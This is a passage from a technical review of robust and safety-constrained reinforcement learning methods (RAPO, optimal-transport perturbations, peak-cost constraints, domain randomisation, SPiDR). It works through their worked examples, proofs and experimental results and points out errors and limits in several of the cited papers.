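The adversary clearly helped on the pole task. On the task with three kinds of stock, it helped only in combination with the augmented multiplier, and that version met all the constraints except at the largest changes in the dynamics. On the task with one kind of stock it brought no benefit, and the longer-trained constrained algorithms ended with similar scores whether or not they had trained against an adversary. Much of the advantage the paper reports for its method is faster learning. After 20,000 steps on the pole task, MDPO-Robust-Lag averaged a score of 34, while the corresponding robust version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, averaged −39. After 200,000 steps the scores were 37 and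 32.

Bossens and Nitanda caution that even this many test environments may not include the worst one. The tests therefore cannot rule out a violation like the one in the flight example.

Training the kernel by gradient removes the jumps caused by sorting, but not those caused by the multiplier. When a constraint becomes active or inactive, its multiplier changes and the adversary's goal may change suddenly, as it does in the two-state example when the multiplier passes 1. The algorithm normally takes smaller policy steps as training goes on, so the policy may not recover if this happens late. In the experiments, the program therefore restarts the step-size schedule whenever one update changes any of the kernel's parameters by more than half the largest distance allowed from the nominal value.

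### When the model is also being learned

These methods fix the nominal model and the uncertainty set before the policy starts to learn. An agent that can act in the real environment could instead improve its model as it learns. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause proposed such a method, RH-UCRL, in 2021 for problems without constraints. It tracks which dynamics are still consistent with the data. It chooses the agent's policy by assuming the most favourable of these dynamics and the strongest adversary, then chooses the adversary's behaviour against that policy by assuming the least favourable dynamics. The optimistic step leads the agent to try promising behaviour it has little data on, and the pessimistic step exposes the policy to the disturbances most likely to defeat it.

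Robust constrained H-UCRL, published in April 2026, applies optimistic and pessimistic evaluation to constrained problems, using a learned model and an adversary. It has bounds on constraint violation and on regret, the total return lost during learning compared with the best policy.

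## Approximations for continuous control

Many of the counterexamples above hold even when a program has the exact worst-case values, which it cannot compute for a walking robot. The robot's state is a list of positions and velocities, and dividing 17 such numbers into only ten intervals each would give $10^{17}$ states. The robust Bellman equation also requires a separate minimisation over all probability distributions on a continuous space for every state and action. The values come from a neural network, so no general formula gives the minimum, and gradient steps may miss it.

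Most physics simulators are deterministic, so an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A KL ball around such a simulator contains only that simulator, because a KL ball cannot add transitions. The neural-network version of RCPO avoids this problem by describing the kernel with normal distributions. Other methods work with one or a few next states per action. They learn to shift the observed next state, reweight the predictions of several simulators, or add a penalty to the critic's target. Any constraint in these methods is an upper limit on a cost.

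### Shifting the observed next state

*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan et al., 2023) defines the uncertainty set by transport cost. The transport cost between two distributions is the lowest average cost of moving the probability of one onto the other, where moving it from $\hat s$ to $s'$ costs $d(\hat s,s')$. The set contains every next-state distribution whose transport cost from the nominal one is at most $\varepsilon$. Unlike a KL ball, it can include distributions that put the robot in states the simulator never reaches.

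A duality theorem by Blanchet and Murthy turns the search over distributions into a search over one number and, for each observed next state, a search over nearby states:

$$\min_q\mathbb{E}_q[V]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim P_0}\Big[\min_{s'}\big(V(s')+\lambda\,d(\hat s,s')\big)\Big]-\lambda\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

A program can estimate the right-hand side from samples, without a model of $P_0$. Queeney and colleagues conclude that the worst case is always a function that moves each observed next state to one other state, within the average budget.

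This is not quite true for deterministic simulators. Suppose the simulator always puts a drone 2 metres from a wall, the value is 10 in open air and 0 at the wall, and the budget allows an average squared shift of 1. A function can move the drone by at most 1 metre, which leaves the value at 10. But a distribution that puts the drone at the wall a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves it in place also meets the budget, and its expected value is 7.5. The dual formula gives the same value, at $\lambda=2.5$. The proof picks one minimising state for each observed state, but here two states tie and only a mixture of them uses the budget exactly. All the tasks in the paper's experiments have deterministic dynamics, so the shifts can miss some of the worst case.

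Training goes as follows:

1. The agent acts in a single training environment, and the program stores every transition.
2. One network learns to shift the stored next states so that the reward critic's value falls. A second network learns to shift them so that the cost critic's value rises.
3. Each critic learns from a target that uses its own shifted next state.
4. The policy update switches between lowering the cost and raising the reward, as in CRPO.

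The shifts exist only in the critics' targets, so no adversary disturbs the robot during training. The agent therefore learns on the states of the undisturbed environment, which is the same mismatch as in the method of Mankowitz and colleagues.

The networks change each coordinate of the step from $s$ to $\hat s$ by a percentage, 2% on average and 4% at most. If a drone moves 10 centimetres forward in one step, a typical shift is 2 millimetres. If it does not move sideways, the network cannot push it sideways, so this set excludes a crosswind on a drone flying straight. The program also averages the budget over all stored transitions, so the network can make larger shifts where they do the most damage.

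Queeney and colleagues tested five tasks with a swinging pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The safety limit allowed up to 100 unsafe steps in each 1,000-step episode. Each test changed one physical parameter: the pole's length by up to 25%, the walker's torso length by up to two thirds, or the density of the four-legged robot's torso by up to half. The table gives the share of policies and test environments that met the limit, and the reward and cost relative to ordinary safe training.

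| Training method | Met the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal-transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary controls 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary controls 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Domain randomisation, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
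| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

RAMU, an earlier method by Queeney and Benosman, guards against bad distributions over models instead of the single worst model. The stronger adversary matched the perturbations on safety, but it earned less reward and caused the highest costs during training, which matters if the training data come from a real machine. When a multiplier replaced CRPO's switching, 92% of tests met the limit with perturbations, compared with 62% for ordinary training.

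### A learned temperature for KL balls

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) keeps the KL ball and uses several simulators to create the missing randomness. Its method, RAPO, maximises reward and has no safety constraint. RAPO starts from the KL formula given earlier, rewritten with $\tau=1/\eta$, which Kim and Sreenath call the dual temperature, so the last term becomes $-\sigma/\tau$.

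A larger temperature $\tau$ puts more weight on next states with low values, and at the right $\tau$ the reweighted distribution lies at the KL radius $\sigma$. For the pair $(s_0,a_1)$ in the two-state example, the right temperature is 1.51, which gives the correct worst-case expectation of 0.909. Halving the temperature gives 0.868, and doubling it gives 0.879. If the expectation is exact, a wrong temperature always makes the estimate too low, because the formula takes a maximum over $\tau$. Kim and Sreenath show that, close to the right temperature, this underestimate grows only with the square of the temperature error.

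The right temperature differs between state-action pairs, and searching for it at each one is slow. RAPO therefore trains a network, AdvNet, to predict it from the state and action. The printed algorithms then correct the prediction by bisection, which is the kind of search the network was meant to replace. The main-text algorithm subtracts $\sigma/\tau$ when computing the target, as the formula requires, but the detailed listing omits this term. In the two-state example, the estimate without the term is 0.996, compared with a nominal expectation of 1.091, so the omission removes almost half of the intended pessimism.

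The other part of RAPO works at the level of whole models. The program builds an ensemble of deterministic simulators with different masses, friction and so on. It scores simulator $k$ by the average critic value $h_k$ of the next states it predicts, and gives it the weight

$$w_k\propto\rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is its original weight. The program chooses $\beta$ so that the KL divergence between the new and old weights equals a second budget. It draws a handful of next states from this reweighted ensemble, and the dual temperature then shifts weight towards the worst of them. Kim and Sreenath argue that the resulting robustness extends beyond the sampled simulators. But reweighting can only favour next states that some simulator in the ensemble has predicted.

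In the algorithm, the agent acts only in the nominal simulator, and the adverse dynamics last for a single step inside the critic's target, although the paper describes the method as producing worst-case rollouts within a divergence bound. The bound also applies to each step separately, so the discounted total over a trajectory can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the one-step bound, or 100 times at a discount factor of 0.99.

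Kim and Sreenath justify the policy update with a robust version of the performance difference formula. It equates the gain in robust return with the old policy's advantages under its own worst-case kernel, averaged over the states that the new policy visits under its own worst-case kernel and divided by $1-\gamma$. The two sides can differ because the new policy's worst-case kernel need not be the worst one for the old policy's values. For a rectangular uncertainty set, the right-hand side is still a lower bound on the gain. Using this bound requires sampling states that the new policy visits under its worst-case kernel, but RAPO samples states under the nominal kernel.

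The main experiments scaled the mass, inertia, friction or motor torque of a simulated walker by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, one parameter at a time. Kim and Sreenath compared RAPO with PPO, PPO with domain randomisation, RARL (the robust adversarial method of Pinto and co-authors) and EPOpt, which concentrates on the simulators where the policy does worst. RAPO earned about as much reward as PPO for factors between 0.8 and 1.2, and more than any other method outside that range. The ranking was similar for three other simulated bodies.

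A harder task was to steer a load hanging from a four-rotor drone along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 metres. The test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 metre cable, with random forces up to twice as strong as in training.

| Method | Crashes in harder test | Error in harder test (cm) | Error in training range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
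| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The errors exclude flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed often look better, so RAPO's advantage is probably larger than the difference in errors. Kim and Sreenath report 20 test flights, but 12% and 16% are not possible results for 20 flights. Even with no crashes in 20 flights, the true crash rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

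### Limiting the largest cost on a trajectory

A limit on total cost can hide a single disaster. A flight with many small costs may have the same total as one with a single crash. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the largest cost on the trajectory instead. They compute it with the recursion

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,c(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{c(s),\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[V(s')\big]\Big\},$$

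and require the highest value over all starting states and all kernels in the uncertainty set to stay below a limit $b$. With $\gamma=1$ and deterministic dynamics, the recursion carries the largest cost on the trajectory back to the start.

The constraint is weaker when outcomes are random, because the recursion averages over next states before taking the maximum. In the paper's cart-pole task, ending an episode early has a cost of 10 and the limit is 2, so a policy with a 20% chance of ending early and no other costs would just meet the limit.

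Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that a peak-cost constraint can produce a duality gap even under a single known kernel. In their example, the agent can stop, which earns 4 at no cost, or continue, which earns 8 at a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost limit is 0.4. The best policy stops with probability 0.2 at each step and earns 25.7, while the Lagrangian problem has a value of 64.8. (The paper prints the multiplier as −152 instead of 152, but the gap is correct.) The example also shows that the constraint is weak, since the best policy continues at the first step 80% of the time and its peak cost is then 0.5, which is above the limit.

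Because of the gap, the method avoids multipliers. Like RNPG, it minimises the larger of two numbers: the robust objective cost divided by a large constant $\beta$, and the excess over the limit. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that an exact solution does at least as well on the objective as the best feasible policy and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\beta\ge1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the condition is $\beta\ge1{,}000$. The proof requires an objective cost between 0 and 1 at every step. Positive rewards make the objective cost negative, so the excess over the limit can be the larger number even when the policy meets the limit. Training then keeps lowering the peak cost instead of earning more reward. There is no proof that the neural-network training finds an exact solution.

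To approximate the worst case, the method adds the integral-probability-metric penalty described earlier, which is the radius times the length of the critic's weight vector. That formula assumes fixed features, but a neural network learns its features. If training doubles every feature and halves every weight, the values stay the same but the penalty halves. A fixed radius therefore does not correspond to a fixed set of dynamics.

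In the cart-pole test, the robust method had a peak cost of zero under random changes in gravity four times as large as in training. A version trained without gravity noise also stayed below the limit, while an ordinary primal-dual method exceeded it. On a simulated running robot, the robust method was safe and earned the most reward under changed gravity. But only the robust method had trained with noisy gravity, so the results do not show how much the penalty contributed. The running robot is also a weak test of the constraint because its cost depends only on the torques the policy chooses, so a policy that never exceeds a torque of 0.6 meets the limit under any dynamics.

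### Domain randomisation averages over the dynamics

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters and maximises the average return. It is the standard approach in robotics because it needs no adversary and many simulators can run in parallel. If the problem has a constraint, the average cost over the simulators must stay within the limit.

A policy can satisfy a constraint on average across simulators and still violate it in some of them. Suppose half the simulators in the two-state example use $p=0.25$ and half use $p=0.75$, and the constraint return must be at least 0.3. The policy that always takes $a_1$ satisfies the constraint on average, with a return of 0.38, but its constraint return is only 0.22 in half of the simulators.

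As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, found this kind of failure on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Policies trained with domain randomisation met their cost limits in simulation and clearly broke them on the hardware. As and colleagues prove that the real cost exceeds the simulated average by at most

$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\times\text{the average distance between simulated and real next states},$$

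where $L$ limits how fast the future cost changes from one state to another. The real next states are unknown before deployment. SPiDR therefore runs several simulators from the same state and action, measures how much their predictions vary, and adds a multiple of this variance to the cost. Any ordinary safe training method can then use the new cost.

SPiDR met the limits on both machines. The guarantee holds only if the added cost is at least as large as the effect of the real gap. If all the simulators leave out the same physical effect, their predictions may agree and still be wrong. But in one test of this kind, a simulated race-car task where the training simulator lacked some of the effects in the test environment, SPiDR was the only method to meet the constraint.

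### How the estimates go wrong

A weak adversary makes a policy look safer than it is, because a search that stops early overstates the robust return. In the two-state example, an adversary that raises $p$ only from 0.5 to 0.6 finds a constraint return of 0.33 for the policy that always takes $a_1$. This meets a threshold of 0.3, but the true worst case is 0.22. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez note that adversarial training needs a balance between the abilities of the agent and its adversary, so a stronger adversary is not always better.

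Too few samples also make the estimated worst-case value too high in RAPO, because the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average. With two sampled next states per target in the two-state example, the average estimate at the right temperature is 0.957 instead of 0.909. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge this bias and suggest subtracting a correction. When they varied the number of simulators, the normalised return on a four-legged body called Ant rose from 0.50 with 4 simulators to 0.62 with 16, and was 0.61 with 32. The experiment shows how many simulators help training, but not how close the estimates are to the true worst case. Queeney and colleagues did not measure that gap for their perturbation networks either.

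Errors in the critic push the estimate the other way, because minimisation favours values the critic has underestimated. If 16 next states are all worth 10 and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate is about 8.2 on average. A bias of that size in every target would add up to about 175 at a discount factor of 0.99. With a KL budget of radius 0.02 and many samples, the same errors lower the estimate by only about 0.2 per target. For a constraint cost, the adversary favours overestimates, which makes the policy more cautious than necessary.

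The two kinds of error have opposite signs, so a plausible estimate may still contain both. None of the three robust methods comes with a measurement of the critic's error in the worst case. Kim and Sreenath cite maps in which RAPO's values rise across the whole range of each parameter as evidence that training leaves no blind spots. But the maps use the learned critic for everything after the first step, so its mistakes would not show in them.

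Tests in changed environments don't rely on the critic, but they cover little of the uncertainty set. Kim and Sreenath's walker has four parameters with 11 values each, or 14,641 combinations, and changing one parameter at a time covers 41 of them. Queeney and colleagues varied one parameter per robot, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues varied only gravity. In most of these tests the parameters also stay fixed throughout an episode, whereas the worst kernel in a rectangular set can combine a heavy body in one state with a light one in another. A policy that passes all these tests may therefore still not be robustly feasible.

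An uncertainty set that is too large makes the policy too cautious. In the tests of Queeney and colleagues, doubling the adversary's share of the actions from 5% to 10% raised the share of tests that met the safety limit from 82% to 88%, but lowered the relative reward from 1.05 to 0.95. They tried only one size for their own perturbations, so it is unclear at what size those would make the policy too cautious. Kim and Sreenath prove a bound on how far the robust return can fall below the nominal one, but at a discount factor of 0.99 and a KL radius of 0.01 the bound allows a difference of 1,400, even though no return can exceed 100. Their drone experiment is more informative. Within the training range, RAPO's error was only 0.1 cm larger than PPO's.

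SPiDR's added cost also rules out some policies that would be safe in reality. On the four-legged robot, As and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of performance. On the race car, SPiDR's more cautious policies collected more reward than the faster ones from domain randomisation, because the faster ones often overshot the target.
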